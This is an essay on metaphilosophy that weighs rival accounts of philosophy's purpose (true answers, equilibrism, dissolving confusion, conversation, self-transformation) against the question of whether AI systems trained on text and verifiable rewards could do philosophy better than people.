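# What Philosophy Is For, and Whether AI Could Do It Better Than People

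## The question and the ideas it rests on

Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is, how it works and what it is for. Philosophers have never agreed on what it is for. Some want it to give true answers, some to help us understand the options, some to free us from confusion, and some to change the person doing the thinking. The disagreement has become practical because language models, AI systems that learn from text how to produce it, now write philosophy. Weinberg (2026), in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession’s Response to the Use of AI in Research*, mentions AI-written articles in peer-reviewed journals, AI-written referee reports, and a great many AI-generated submissions at some journals. Whether such systems could do philosophy better than people depends a good deal on what the work is, so it helps to start with a small piece of it.

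### A philosopher at work

Can facts alone ever settle what someone ought to do? A philosopher would probably begin with a distinction. Descriptive claims are about how things are ("Bertie is single"), and normative claims are about how things should be ("Bertie should marry"). A long tradition, usually traced to David Hume, holds that no pile of descriptive claims is enough to establish a normative one. Against that tradition somebody might offer the following argument, which Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, use as an example:

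1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

Both premises look descriptive, since one is about what a woman believes and the other is about how reliable she is, but the conclusion is an "ought" claim.

The first premise is descriptive, even though it contains the word "ought". Suppose Aunt Dahlia is a hopeless judge of marriages. It can still be a fact that she believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and a friend who thinks he shouldn't can report that fact without contradiction. The second premise looks descriptive but makes a normative claim. If everything Dahlia believes is true, then whenever she believes that people ought to do something, they ought to do it. The argument doesn't work without that claim. A defender could still insist that a claim about which beliefs are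 true is descriptive, whatever the beliefs are about. The disagreement would then be about what "descriptive" means, which is a narrower and more precise question than the original one.

An *argument*, in this sense, is a set of premises offered in support of a conclusion, like the three lines about Aunt Dahlia. It is *valid* if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. "All fish have gills; whales are fish; so whales have gills" is valid, even though whales are not fish. An argument is *sound* if it is valid and its premises are true. "All mammals breathe air; whales are mammals; so whales breathe air" is sound. Both replies to the Dahlia argument accept that it is valid. Philosophers do sometimes find invalid reasoning in each other's arguments, but they mostly disagree about premises.

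A claim is *a priori* if a person can know it by thinking, without observation, such as the claim that no bachelor is married. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that philosophy is mostly a priori and gives Newcomb's problem as an example. A player can take a closed box alone or also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. No experiment can show which choice is rational. If philosophy is mostly a priori, AI philosophy would at least avoid the delays of physical experiments.

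An *intuition* is a judgement that seems true before any argument for it, such as the judgement that it would be wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley, even to save five people on the track. A *thought experiment* is an imagined case used to test a claim. The trolley case, a famous example, tests the claim that only consequences matter. If that claim is true, pushing the man should be no worse than pulling a lever that diverts the trolley onto one person, since both kill one person to save five. Many people would accept pulling the lever but not pushing the man. This counts against the claim, though philosophers dispute how strongly.

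### What "for" can mean

Daily Nous' *Two Cultures of Philosophy* put two claims up for discussion. The first is that anyone who thinks AI could improve philosophy is mistaken about a central point of philosophy, and the second is that the same is true of anyone who thinks AI could not. Choosing between them is difficult partly because "point" can mean at least four things.

It can mean the philosopher's aim, which in the Dahlia case might be the truth about whether an "ought" can follow from an "is". It can mean the product, such as a written argument, an objection or a journal article. It can mean the method. Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, describes a common one, in which a philosopher proposes a definition of knowledge or a theory of right action, tests it on unusual cases, and goes back and forth between the theory and the intuitions, giving the intuitions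 real but finite weight. Or it can mean the value to people, such as helping a reader decide more wisely or the philosopher think more clearly.

An activity's aim, product and value can differ. Someone may aim at the truth about free will, never reach it, and still leave behind a distinction that lawyers find useful. A crossword is a more extreme case. Its aim is to fill the grid, but nobody wants a full grid. The value is in the solving, so a machine that filled in every crossword would achieve the aim and deliver the product without benefiting the solvers. People who disagree about AI disagree partly about how much philosophy resembles a crossword.

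### What "better" can mean

In its most ambitious sense, "better" means that AI could produce arguments and objections that the best human philosophers would not have found. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a prototype with that ambition. It splits a philosophical question into tasks (investigating sources, developing arguments, examining objections) and keeps the results so that later inquiries can build on them or attack them. Clay says it should meet a standard "demanding enough to challenge the best philosophers working on the question".

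A more modest claim is that AI could produce the same work faster and in greater quantity. The philosopher Jonathan Weisberg thinks that AI, with a little human guidance, can now produce in a few hours the kind of paper that makes up 95% of what philosophers publish. News For Wombats quotes this passage in *Philosophy and the robot overlords* (2026) and calls it hyperbolic. In *AI for Philosophy*, Strohmaier (2026) expects philosophy to become capital-intensive, with AI systems driving a significant portion of research.

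AI could also produce better results for people who use philosophy. Clay gives the example of a laboratory whose AI research system helped write its own tests, and which must now decide how much authority the system should have. The laboratory needs a well-grounded answer before it must act, and it may not care whether the reasoning would impress a journal.

Eric Schliesser, whom News For Wombats also quotes, foresees a point at which language models edit, referee and summarise all the papers and are in effect their only readers. Output could then grow a hundredfold without benefiting anyone. A commenter at Daily Nous argued that if philosophy is good for people, producing it sooner lets more people benefit, provided the work is no worse. This argument also assumes that people benefit from the finished work. Anyone who thinks the value of philosophy lies in doing it, as with a crossword,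 would see no gain in speed.

### How language models learn

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values. In the first stage of training, pretraining, developers adjust those values so that the model more accurately predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a vast body of text. In the second, supervised finetuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers. In the third, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, calls these three stages the stable recipe until 2025, when laboratories added a major new stage, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards.

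A verifiable task is one whose result a program can check reliably. The model attempts a mathematics problem, usually many times, and the checker scores each attempt. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) gives the simplest scoring rule:

R(y, y\*) = 1 if y ≡ y\*, and 0 otherwise,

where y is the model's answer, y\* is the correct one, and ≡ means "equivalent to", since a model may write 0.5 where the key has 1/2. Training then makes the successful attempts more probable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists checkers for other fields: unit tests for computer programs, proof assistants such as Lean for formal proofs, wins and losses for games. Its explanation of the advantage is that a fixed checker, unlike a model of human preferences, has no learned errors for the training to exploit, although a weak set of tests can still let a bad program through.

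Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy reports that models trained this way came to break problems into intermediate steps and go back and forth over them, which looks to people like reasoning. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) attributes the success in programming to a division of labour in which the model searches for candidate programs and an independent checker confirms the ones that work, without having to discover them. Progress has been greatest where such checkers exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found especially marked improvement in mathematics, coding and autonomous operation. By its publication in February, leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions.

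Philosophy has nothing to use as y\*. Cooper and colleagues define a conceptual question as one with no accessible correct answer and no widely accepted method for finding one, but on which people can still make progress by considering arguments. For example, whether a set of axioms for a voting system is consistent is a mathematical question, while which properties the system ought to have is a conceptual one. For conceptual questions, developers fall back on human preferences or on rubrics that break quality into separate criteria, as *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes. Someone then has to decide what deserves a high score. Cooper and colleagues also point out that training a model hard to please its users may make it worse at judging arguments.

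Even an answer key can be wrong. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports scientific tasks on which the reference solution and the checker used the same method and made the same mistake, so every correct answer was marked wrong. In science, the remedy is to substitute the expected answer back into the original problem, but it is hard to think of an equivalent check for an answer about free will.

Still, the missing signal may matter less than it seems. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a model's score on a standard mathematics test rose from 71.6 to 79.8 after training on mathematics with known answers, and to 79.2 when it was trained instead on open-ended chat without reference answers. If ability carries over that easily, some of what models learn from proofs and programs might help them with philosophy, though chat and school mathematics are both fairly different from metaphysics. Bentham's Bulldog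 argues more broadly that humans evolved under selection for reproduction, not for solving Newcomb's problem, and that philosophical ability came along with general intelligence. The same might happen in machines, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. Bentham's Bulldog also concedes the main worry, which is that reasoning may only make beliefs more coherent, so that a system with the wrong starting points would end up consistent but wrong.

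### Where the question came from

The complaint that philosophy has no easy way to check its claims is about 350 years old. In *The True Method*, a short text probably from 1677, Leibniz asked why proof had succeeded only in mathematics. He answered that mathematics provides its own tests, which need only pen and paper. For example, someone can check the claim that 1,677 times 365 is 612,105 by casting out nines, which means adding up the digits of each number until a single digit is left. Here 1,677 gives 3, 365 gives 5 and 612,105 gives 6. Multiplying 3 by 5 gives 15, whose digits also add up to 6. A mismatch would have proved an error. In physics such tests are expensive, and Leibniz thought that in metaphysics they would take a miracle.

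The remedy was to be a system of symbols that expressed all thoughts as exactly as numerals express numbers. Couturat (2012), in *The Logic of Leibniz*, explains that each symbol would have a single fixed meaning, simple ideas would combine into complex ones by rule, and a fallacy would be as visible on the page as a spelling mistake. Two philosophers who disagreed could say "Let us calculate!" and settle the question with their pens.

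Leibniz added that calculation can establish only what follows from the information given. It would quickly confirm that the argument about Aunt Dahlia is valid, but not whether "everything she believes is true" is a descriptive claim, because somebody has to settle that before writing the sentence in symbols. Leibniz admitted that the language would be very difficult to create. Much of the philosophy would be done in creating it.

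The modern discussion among philosophers owes much to *“Hey Sophi”, or How Much Philosophy Will Computers Do?* (2021), a post by Justin Weinberg, the editor of Daily Nous, a news site for the profession. Weinberg was responding to IBM's Project Debater, a program that argued against skilled human debaters, and to the language model GPT-3. He suggested that philosophy produces something like a map of the unknown, with questions and theories as places and arguments as the roads between them, and imagined a computer assistant, Sophi, that could give directions. In his example, a user asks how someone who judges acts only by their consequences could argue that past and future are as real as the present. The user still chooses the destination, while Sophi finds routes to it, ranks them by how widely philosophers accept the premises, and marks the objections along the way.

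Weinberg thought the most likely obstacle was philosophers, who might refuse to help make arguments intelligible to machines or see little need for more "efficient" philosophy. In the comments, Kenny Easwaran compared the idea to proof assistants in mathematics, which a few enthusiasts can use and improve before others adopt them, and Graham Clay listed tools that might summarise, formalise or reason. Clay and Caleb Ontiveros published their own proposals that year but set aside systems that could do core philosophical work themselves. Five years later, Clay wrote that they had been "not bullish enough". The two are now building Pensatura, which uses Lean to check the arguments it can formalise. Weinberg was ambivalent when he introduced Clay's post, partly because he doubted that philosophy is about producing answers.

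AI developers came to the question differently, because their systems have to act where ethics is unsettled. In a passage quoted by the Prindle Institute, Anthropic asks its model Claude to do what "a deeply and skillfully ethical person" would do, which leaves open what such a person would do in a hard case. Daily Nous' *Philosophers and Anthropic's Claude* (2025) noted that Amanda Askell, the head of "character training" at Anthropic, has a doctorate in philosophy. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, argues that AIs will often have to extend human concepts to situations unlike any in their training, and that deciding how a concept applies to an unfamiliar case is a large part of what philosophers do. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced systems to become capable of this by default, but worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it in a way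 that people would endorse on reflection.

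## Rival accounts of what philosophy is for

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey, an online poll of professional philosophers, included a question about which aim of philosophy matters most. Respondents could choose several answers. Understanding was the most common choice (56%), followed by truth or knowledge (42%), wisdom (31%), goodness or justice (23%) and happiness (13%). Only 18% chose truth or knowledge alone. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers call their grouping of these options somewhat arbitrary. They also accept the complaint that their questions favoured certain traditions, above all analytic philosophy, the style of explicit argument that dominates English-speaking departments.

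The survey's options reflect at least five accounts with serious defenders. On these accounts, philosophy is for finding true answers, understanding the possible positions, clearing up confusion, changing the thinker, or taking part in a conversation that never has to end. Philosophers have argued about God, free will and the mind for well over two thousand years without agreeing, and the case for each account depends a good deal on how well it explains this disagreement.

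### True answers

People who ask whether we have free will usually want to know the answer, and on one account the purpose of philosophy is to find such answers. Timothy Williamson defends a view of this kind in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007). He sees philosophy as an inquiry into how things are, much like a science, even though philosophers can do most of it from an armchair.

Suppose a woman glances at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. Her belief is true and she has a good reason for it, but most philosophers would deny that she knows the time. In 1963 Edmund Gettier used cases like this against the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Beebee (2018), in *Philosophical Scepticism and the Aims of Philosophy*, reports Williamson's explanation of how we can learn about knowledge from the armchair, by imagining such cases. He thinks we use an everyday skill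 of judging what would be true if things were a certain way, just as we judge that you would have missed the bus if your alarm hadn't gone off. People are generally good at this, so philosophers need no mysterious faculty of intuition.

The best evidence that philosophy is for finding the truth is how philosophers behave. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers points out that most analytic philosophy consists of asserting theses and arguing for them. He suspects that most philosophers do philosophy mainly to find the truth, and says he does too.

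But Chalmers also gives the most careful version of the case against thinking that philosophers are succeeding. In outline it runs:

1. Philosophers have not converged much on answers to the big questions.
2. If they have not converged much on answers, they have not converged much on true answers.
3. So they have not converged much on true answers.

The big questions are the ones that philosophers of a given time would put on a short list, such as how mind and body are related or whether there is a god. Convergence is the growth of agreement between the start and the end of a period. "Much" means as much as mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists have managed on their own big questions in the same period. To measure agreement, Chalmers suggests Krippendorff's alpha:

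α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ,

where Dₒ is how often people actually disagree and Dₑ is how often they would disagree by chance. If chance means tossing a coin, a group that splits evenly on a yes-or-no question scores 0, because two members picked at random disagree half the time, as coin-tossers would. In a group that splits 90 to 10, two members disagree 18% of the time, so the score is 1 − 0.18/0.5, or 0.64. Complete agreement scores 1.

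The second premise could be false, though it sounds like a truth of logic. If scientists had mostly converged on falsehoods, philosophers could have converged less overall and still have reached more truths. Chalmers finds this unlikely. Scientific theories often turn out wrong in detail, but scientists have probably agreed on the truth about coarse questions with only a few possible answers, such as whether species evolved.

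The argument depends mostly on its first premise, which the 2009 PhilPapers Survey supports. Bourget and Chalmers sent thirty questions to about 2,000 philosophers at 99 leading departments, and about 47% replied. Only one view, that there is an external world and scepticism about it is mistaken, got more than 80% support. On 23 of the thirty questions, the most popular view got less than 60%. In ethics, 26% favoured deontology (some acts are wrong whatever good they would do), 24% consequentialism (only consequences count) and 18% virtue ethics (good character comes first).

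A single survey can show disagreement, but not whether it is shrinking. Chalmers would have liked results from 1809 and 1909. Lacking those, Chalmers compares two lists of problems. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert posed 23, of which mathematicians had clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven by the time Chalmers's paper appeared in 2014. In 1912 Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy*, and none of its problems has led to universal agreement. The 2020 survey adds a second, much shorter comparison. These are the percentages supporting some well-known views at comparable departments:

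| View | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| There is an external world, and scepticism about it is mistaken | 81.6 | 83.2 |
| There is no god | 72.8 | 74.2 |
| Free will is compatible with determinism | 59.1 | 62.8 |
| There are objective moral truths | 56.4 | 59.9 |
| The mind is physical | 56.5 | 57.4 |
| Consequentialism | 23.6 | 21.3 |

Most of the leading views gained a little support in the eleven years between the surveys. At that rate, philosophers would take centuries to agree about the mind, though eleven years is too short a period to extrapolate from. Among philosophers who answered both surveys, the shifts were even smaller, mostly under two points.

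Specialists agree with each other more than non-specialists do on some philosophical questions, and less on others. In Newcomb's problem, the puzzle about the two boxes and the reliable predictor, 23% of decision theorists who took a side would take one box, compared with 46% of other philosophers. But specialists in the theory of knowledge split almost evenly on whether the standards for "knowing" something vary with context, while about 71% of non-specialists who took a side think they do.

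Chalmers's explanation is that opponents of a philosophical argument can nearly always deny a premise without giving up much else. Philosophers rarely have premises as firm as a mathematician's axioms or a chemist's well-replicated experiments. If someone argues that a good and all-powerful god would not allow so much suffering, for example, a believer can reply that god's power or goodness has limits. This reply abandons the simplest version of theism but preserves a more complicated one. Over a few centuries, such exchanges produce what Chalmers calls "sophisticated disagreement".

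The clearest exceptions are negative results. Chalmers's favourite example is Gettier's refutation of the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Even this is less settled than philosophers tend to suppose. In 2020, 24% of those who answered the question accepted that definition or leaned towards it, though some may have meant only that it is close enough.

One reply from defenders of the first account is that questions leave philosophy once somebody finds a way to answer them. Another is that philosophers have learned plenty, just not about the big questions. Williamson has said that philosophers knew much more in 2004 than in 1964, and Chalmers agrees, adding that most of the gains are smaller truths, such as which views rule out which others. In the 2020 survey, 56% of respondents thought there was a lot of philosophical knowledge and only 4% thought there was none. Oxford University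 Press' *Philosophy* (2018) observes that philosophers can't even agree on whether they make progress, and the survey supports this, with 47% answering "a little" and 42% "a lot".

Helton (2024), in *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, questions the assumption behind this measure, that ideal progress would bring agreement. For decades many philosophers rejected the distinction between sentences true by meaning and sentences true because of how the world is. Chalmers thinks this had something to do with the professional power of W. V. Quine, who had attacked the distinction. Agreement of that sort is no evidence of truth. Still, someone who gives up agreement as a sign of progress needs another way to tell whether philosophers are getting closer to the truth, and it isn't obvious what that would be.

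The remaining possibility is that people aren't clever enough. Peter van Inwagen and Colin McGinn have both suggested this, and McGinn, in *Philosophy and AI*, expects philosophers to keep their jobs because they deal with insoluble problems and AI with soluble ones. In a comment below the post, McGinn grants that AI might one day be better at philosophy than people. Chalmers is more hopeful and thinks an ideal reasoner who knew all the fundamental facts of nature could also work out the philosophical truths. If human intelligence does fall short, Chalmers suggests, people could build more intelligent artificial beings, which could build still more intelligent ones, until some could answer the big questions.

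If people deny true premises because they reason badly, better reasoners should come to agree. But if the premises are deniable because nothing settles them, better reasoners would mostly find cleverer ways to deny them.

### Understanding the coherent positions

David and Stephanie Lewis's dialogue "Holes" (1970) shows what a philosophical dispute can look like when both sides reason well. Argle believes that only material things exist, and so has to say that the holes in a piece of cheese are material things. Bargle shows that this leads to strange descriptions of ordinary objects, such as a cardboard tube with a small hole in its side. Argle admits this but thinks a clear and economical theory is worth a little strangeness. Bargle thinks the descriptions are too strange to accept. They agree about the theory's benefits and drawbacks, and disagree only about whether the benefits outweigh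 the drawbacks.

In 1983 David Lewis wrote that philosophers almost never refute a theory conclusively, but they can work out what else they must accept to keep it. He thought each philosopher could reasonably aim to bring their opinions into equilibrium, so that general theories and particular judgements fit together. Their common task is then to discover "what equilibria there are that can withstand examination". Beebee develops this remark into equilibrism, the view that philosophy aims to find and understand the coherent positions, not to settle which is true.

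Beebee has two arguments for this conclusion, the first of which concerns method. Williamson may be right that judging imaginary cases is an everyday skill, but everyday judgements are easier to correct. If I say that you would have missed the bus without your alarm, you can tell me that you were already awake. When two philosophers disagree about whether an imaginary person is morally responsible, they often have no such fact to point to. Appeals to simplicity have a similar problem. Scientists have some reason to trust simple explanations because these have led to successful predictions, whereas theories about holes make no predictions. Even if simplicity were a sign of truth, Argle and Bargle would still have no agreed way to weigh it against common sense.

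The second route starts from disagreement. Suppose Cargle sees an animal in a zoo's zebra enclosure and concludes that it is a zebra. If someone merely mentions that it might be a painted mule, perhaps Cargle can ignore them. But suppose Fargle, who is sensible and well informed, actually believes it is a painted mule and has evidence. The zoo is short of money, a reliable source says it has been disguising cheap animals, and the zebra looked ill last month. Cargle finds this evidence weak but can't rule out that Fargle is right. Beebee thinks that neither of them now knows what the animal is, and that philosophers are in the same position, with less hope of finding out the truth.

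In a 1989 letter that Beebee quotes, Lewis said that when philosophers reach an impasse, the one who is right typically knows it. Beebee replies that philosophy is a joint project. When a detective asks her team what they know about a suspect, it doesn't help if one officer "knows" that the suspect lives with her mother and another "knows" that she shares a flat with her sister. By the same standard, Beebee argues, the philosophical profession as a whole knows very little.

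Chalmers considers that short list the largest disappointment in the practice of philosophy. An equilibrist can accept his figures but see them as roughly what the work should produce. People who start from different assumptions, and who weigh simplicity and common sense differently, develop different positions. Each position then has someone who wants it to succeed and will look for ways to repair it. If philosophers settled on one position early, they would leave most of the others unexplored.

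But why should anyone want a collection of worked-out theories when most of them must be false? *What is the point of philosophy?* (Beebee 2026) gives an answer developed with Ylwa Sjölin Wirling, which is that grasping the theories gives a person "non-factive" understanding, a kind that doesn't require them to be true. Beebee has defended the claim that free will is compatible with determinism, but doesn't know whether it is. Even so, Beebee understands free will better than a first-year student does, from knowing many of the theories, what draws people to each, and what problems each faces. *Understanding with epistemic possibilities* (Sjölin Wirling 2022) compares this with scientific explanations of how something could have happened. A biologist might show how an eye could have evolved in small steps, for instance, without knowing that it evolved by those particular steps.

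Chalmers thinks that settling for understanding means "something of a lowering of our sights". The loss is easiest to see with practical questions. In 2020, 48% of philosophers thought it permissible to eat meat, 27% favoured vegetarianism and 18% veganism. Someone deciding whether to eat meat can learn a lot from the arguments on each side, but still has to choose, and wants to know whether eating it would be wrong.

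Beebee replies that individuals can still take a view by accepting a theory without believing it, an idea borrowed from Bas van Fraassen's philosophy of science. A physicist who accepts a theory about invisible particles can sincerely work within it, defend it and use it to explain new results without believing that the particles exist. This seems fine for theories about holes, but it is harder to imagine giving up meat for life or refusing a medical treatment because of a theory one merely accepts. *Philosophical equilibrism, rationality, and the commitment challenge* (2018) distinguishes three ways disagreement threatens people's commitment to their own theories and concludes that equilibrism deals with only one of them.

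*Realism v Equilibrism about Philosophy* argues that someone who thinks philosophy aims at truth can also want a varied philosophical culture. Similarly, detectives investigate several suspects because they want to find the right one. If so, the value of having many worked-out positions is no reason to prefer equilibrism to the first account.

The two accounts are closer than they look. Beebee says that some long-running disagreements do get resolved and that philosophers should keep trying to resolve them. And a map of positions is useful only if it is accurate, so equilibrists who give up on many of the big truths still rely on many small ones, such as whether two views are compatible or whether a theory implies that the woman with the stopped clock knows the time. Beebee also applies equilibrism to itself, and expects rival accounts of philosophy to end up among the options. *Equilibrism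 in Metaphilosophy* (Kocsis and Tőzsér 2026) collects sixteen chapters on the view, including one in which Graham Bex-Priestley recommends embracing several aims at once.

### Removing confusion

Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work suggests that philosophers may be unable to agree on the answers because there is something wrong with the questions.

One of Wittgenstein's examples comes from Augustine, who wondered how anyone can measure time. The past no longer exists, the future doesn't exist yet, and the present has no length, so there seems to be nothing to measure. Yet people time things every day. Wittgenstein thought Augustine was picturing time as a moving belt, most of it out of sight, and trying to hold a ruler against it. We use the same word, "measure", for lengths and for times, so we naturally expect the same procedure. Once we remember what people do when they time a race, we stop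 expecting this and the puzzle disappears. This doesn't require a discovery about time or a theory of it. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein describes his aim in philosophy as showing a fly the way out of a bottle.

This account explains the history of philosophy rather well. If a question rests on a confusion, we should expect clever people to keep producing rival answers to it indefinitely, each partly convincing. The account also explains why adding more arguments doesn't help.

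The Wittgensteinian account probably doesn't explain enough of that history. Chalmers agrees that people in many debates talk past each other, and thinks that arguments about free will have a significant verbal element. One side may use "free" to mean that nobody forced the person, and the other to mean that the person could have done otherwise in exactly the same circumstances. Sorting this out is progress, but we can then ask whether it is fair to punish people who were free only in the first sense, and that looks like a real question. Chalmers finds that a real disagreement often remains after such clarification, and he thinks it quite implausible that disputes about the mind–body problem and many moral questions are merely verbal. A Wittgensteinian can insist that there must be a deeper confusion that nobody has found yet, but this seems less justified the longer nobody finds one.

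### Voice and conversation

Richard Rorty admired Wittgenstein but drew a different lesson from him. In *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979), Rorty counted Wittgenstein, John Dewey and Martin Heidegger among the "edifying" philosophers, who aim to keep a conversation going rather than to find objective truth. They offer people new ways to describe themselves. A new description can be worth having even if no neutral standard shows that it is more accurate than the old one.

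In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, an August 2026 essay on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, Kaufman uses a related idea against colleagues who do their research with AI. Kaufman complains that defenders of AI keep asking whether anyone would care how a cure for cancer was discovered, as long as it worked. They assume that philosophers are building up a "pile of truths", but Kaufman thinks the history of the subject shows that they never will, because the same theories keep returning after supposed refutations. Kaufman considers philosophy more like literature, because a work of philosophy expresses its author's history and outlook as much as it describes its subject. So it matters whose ideas they are and how the author puts them. Kaufman also sees talking with other philosophers as an essential part of the work, not a way of speeding it up.

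The comparison with literature has some force. Philosophy Now's *The P Word* notes that nobody worries when the latest prize-winning poet is no match for Shakespeare, whereas a physicist who hadn't got past Galileo would look ridiculous. If philosophy is closer to poetry than to physics, Chalmers's figures are not disappointing. The comparison also helps explain why people still read Plato rather than settle for a summary of his doctrines.

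However, unlike poems, philosophical arguments are sometimes refuted. Whether the argument about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs relies on a hidden normative premise doesn't depend on who wrote it. In the comments on Kaufman's essay, one person observed that logic and parts of metaphysics are about proving things, and another claimed to have listed 200 truths that philosophers consider elementary. David Wallace suggested that rejecting the claim that chattel slavery is good might count as an irreversible contribution. Someone warned in reply that such a consensus can flip quickly. That may be true, but a later generation's mistake wouldn't show that the question had no right answer.

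Wallace also thought the essay surprisingly confident for someone who holds that nothing in philosophy gets settled. For example, it assumes that worrying about AI consciousness is simply confused. Kaufman replied that unending controversy is what the essay says philosophy is like, and that philosophy does make progress, though not the kind many philosophers imagine. That seems fair, but it means the essay's own claims about AI are part of that controversy too.

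### Changing the person

Kaufman also accuses AI enthusiasts of forgetting that philosophy is a Socratic exercise. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates meets a man on his way to prosecute his own father for murder, certain that doing so is pious. Socrates asks him what piety is, but each definition the man offers fails, and he hurries off without an answer. The conversation failed if its purpose was to define piety, but it may have done some good if the purpose was to make an overconfident man think twice about the prosecution, though Plato doesn't tell us whether he went ahead with it.

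Pierre Hadot, a historian of ancient thought, argued in *Philosophy as a Way of Life* (1995) that the normal purpose of philosophy in antiquity was to learn to live in a certain way. People joined a school to learn its way of life, and its theories supported that way of life. Hadot reads the *Meditations* of the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius as a set of exercises. Marcus keeps telling himself that he will die, that other people's opinions are not in his power, and that he should do the task in front of him. The repetition would be a flaw in a treatise, but Marcus was practising what he already believed, much as a musician practises scales.

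This account explains how a person can know a truth and be no better for it, which is hard to explain on the other accounts. One of Kaufman's commenters gives the example of asking why rape is wrong. An AI system could probably give a fairly complete answer. Someone who works through the question, alone or with others, may come to see women differently, but the commenter doubts that reading the answer would have that effect.

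The evidence on whether modern academic philosophy changes people for the better is not encouraging. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed American professors about their moral views and behaviour. About 60% of the ethicists rated eating meat as morally bad, against 45% of other philosophers, but the two groups were about equally likely to have eaten meat at their last evening meal. A follower of Hadot could reply that ethicists study theories but don't do the exercises. A more basic problem is that religious conversion, falling in love and joining a cult also change how people live. To say why a philosophical change is an improvement, we seem to need some true beliefs about how to live, or at least some good reasons, and on the first account, philosophy is for finding these.

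### What can be handed over

The last chapter of Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy*, on the value of philosophy, combines several of these accounts. Russell says that philosophy aims at knowledge, as the first account does, but admits that it has rarely produced definite answers. He finds its value largely in its uncertainty, because considering the possible answers makes people less bound by habit, less dogmatic and less absorbed in their private concerns. So the aim he describes is to find true answers, the activity looks a lot like exploring the equilibrists' positions, and the benefit is a change in the person.

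Russell also contrasts philosophy with physical science, in a way that matters a great deal for AI. Physical science, through its inventions, is useful to countless people who know nothing about it. Russell thinks that if philosophy benefits anyone besides those who study it, it does so only through its effects on the lives of those who do.

Some work produces a result that can be handed to other people, while the result of other work, such as solving a crossword, exists only in the person who did it. A vaccine protects people who have never heard of immunology, and it would make no difference to them if a machine had designed it. A simple test of whether a result can be handed over is whether you would have everything you wanted from the work if the finished product arrived overnight. The analogy with a cure for cancer assumes that all of philosophy's results are like the vaccine, and most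 of Kaufman's reply amounts to denying this.

A true answer is the easiest philosophical result to pass on, but philosophers are reluctant to accept one from someone else. LSE's *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) reports Lewis Ross's argument that philosophy has come to resemble a mature science, with thousands of specialised publications, yet philosophers are notoriously sceptical about deferring to each other's work. Ernest Sosa thinks that the humanities need a different kind of knowledge, which *Oiling the Wheels of the Philosophy Machine* (2025) describes as "firsthand intuitive insight". People get it by figuring things out for themselves rather than by relying on someone else's word. If a thoroughly reliable machine announced that consequentialism is true but gave no reasons, that might be all a government needed to choose between health policies, but a philosopher who had spent thirty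 years on the question would probably feel cheated.

On the equilibrist account, philosophy aims at both a map of positions and an understanding of that map. The map can be handed over like any other document, and in the discussion of Kaufman's essay, A. B. Jimenez-Cordero predicted that AI would excel at drawing one, since much of the work consists of trying objections against views in a vast number of combinations. But the understanding Beebee values requires a reader to grasp the map, and philosophers dispute whether anyone can pass on understanding simply by telling people things.

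A work of philosophy can be valuable to both its author and its readers. Wallace asked whether the value of Daniel Dennett's *Elbow Room*, a book about free will, lies mostly in its influence on readers or in the process by which Dennett came to write it. If it lies in the process, AI can't do philosophy; otherwise, the question is whether AI can write books that good, which Wallace thought it clearly couldn't yet and probably wouldn't soon. Mitchell-Yellin, a commenter, replied that a book's value to its author is different from its value to its readers. An author may have good reason to refuse a machine's help even if readers would enjoy the book just as much with it.

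| Account | What success looks like | Who must have the result | Could a machine supply it in principle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | People hold the right answer and have good grounds for it | Whoever needs the answer | Yes, if people have reason to trust the machine |
| Understanding the coherent positions | An accurate map of the positions and their costs, and people who grasp it | Anyone can keep the map, but each reader has to do the understanding | The map, yes; the understanding, only with work by the reader |
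| Removing confusion | The question stops troubling the person who asked it | The confused person | It could offer the clarification, but the person has to see the point |
| Voice and conversation | Someone expresses a distinctive outlook, and others respond | The speaker and the people who answer | It could produce texts and perhaps join in, but it can't have a particular person's outlook for them |
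| Changing the person | Someone thinks or lives better | The person who does the exercise | No, though it might help as a teacher does |

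## Clarifying a concept

Philosophers spend much of their time on conceptual clarification, making vague or confused concepts exact enough to reason with. Scientists do it too. When astronomers discovered Eris, an icy body more massive than Pluto, they couldn't say whether they had found a tenth planet, because "planet" had no accepted definition. In 2006 they adopted one that excluded both Eris and Pluto. Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, uses the episode to show why people sometimes replace a concept that has served them well for centuries.

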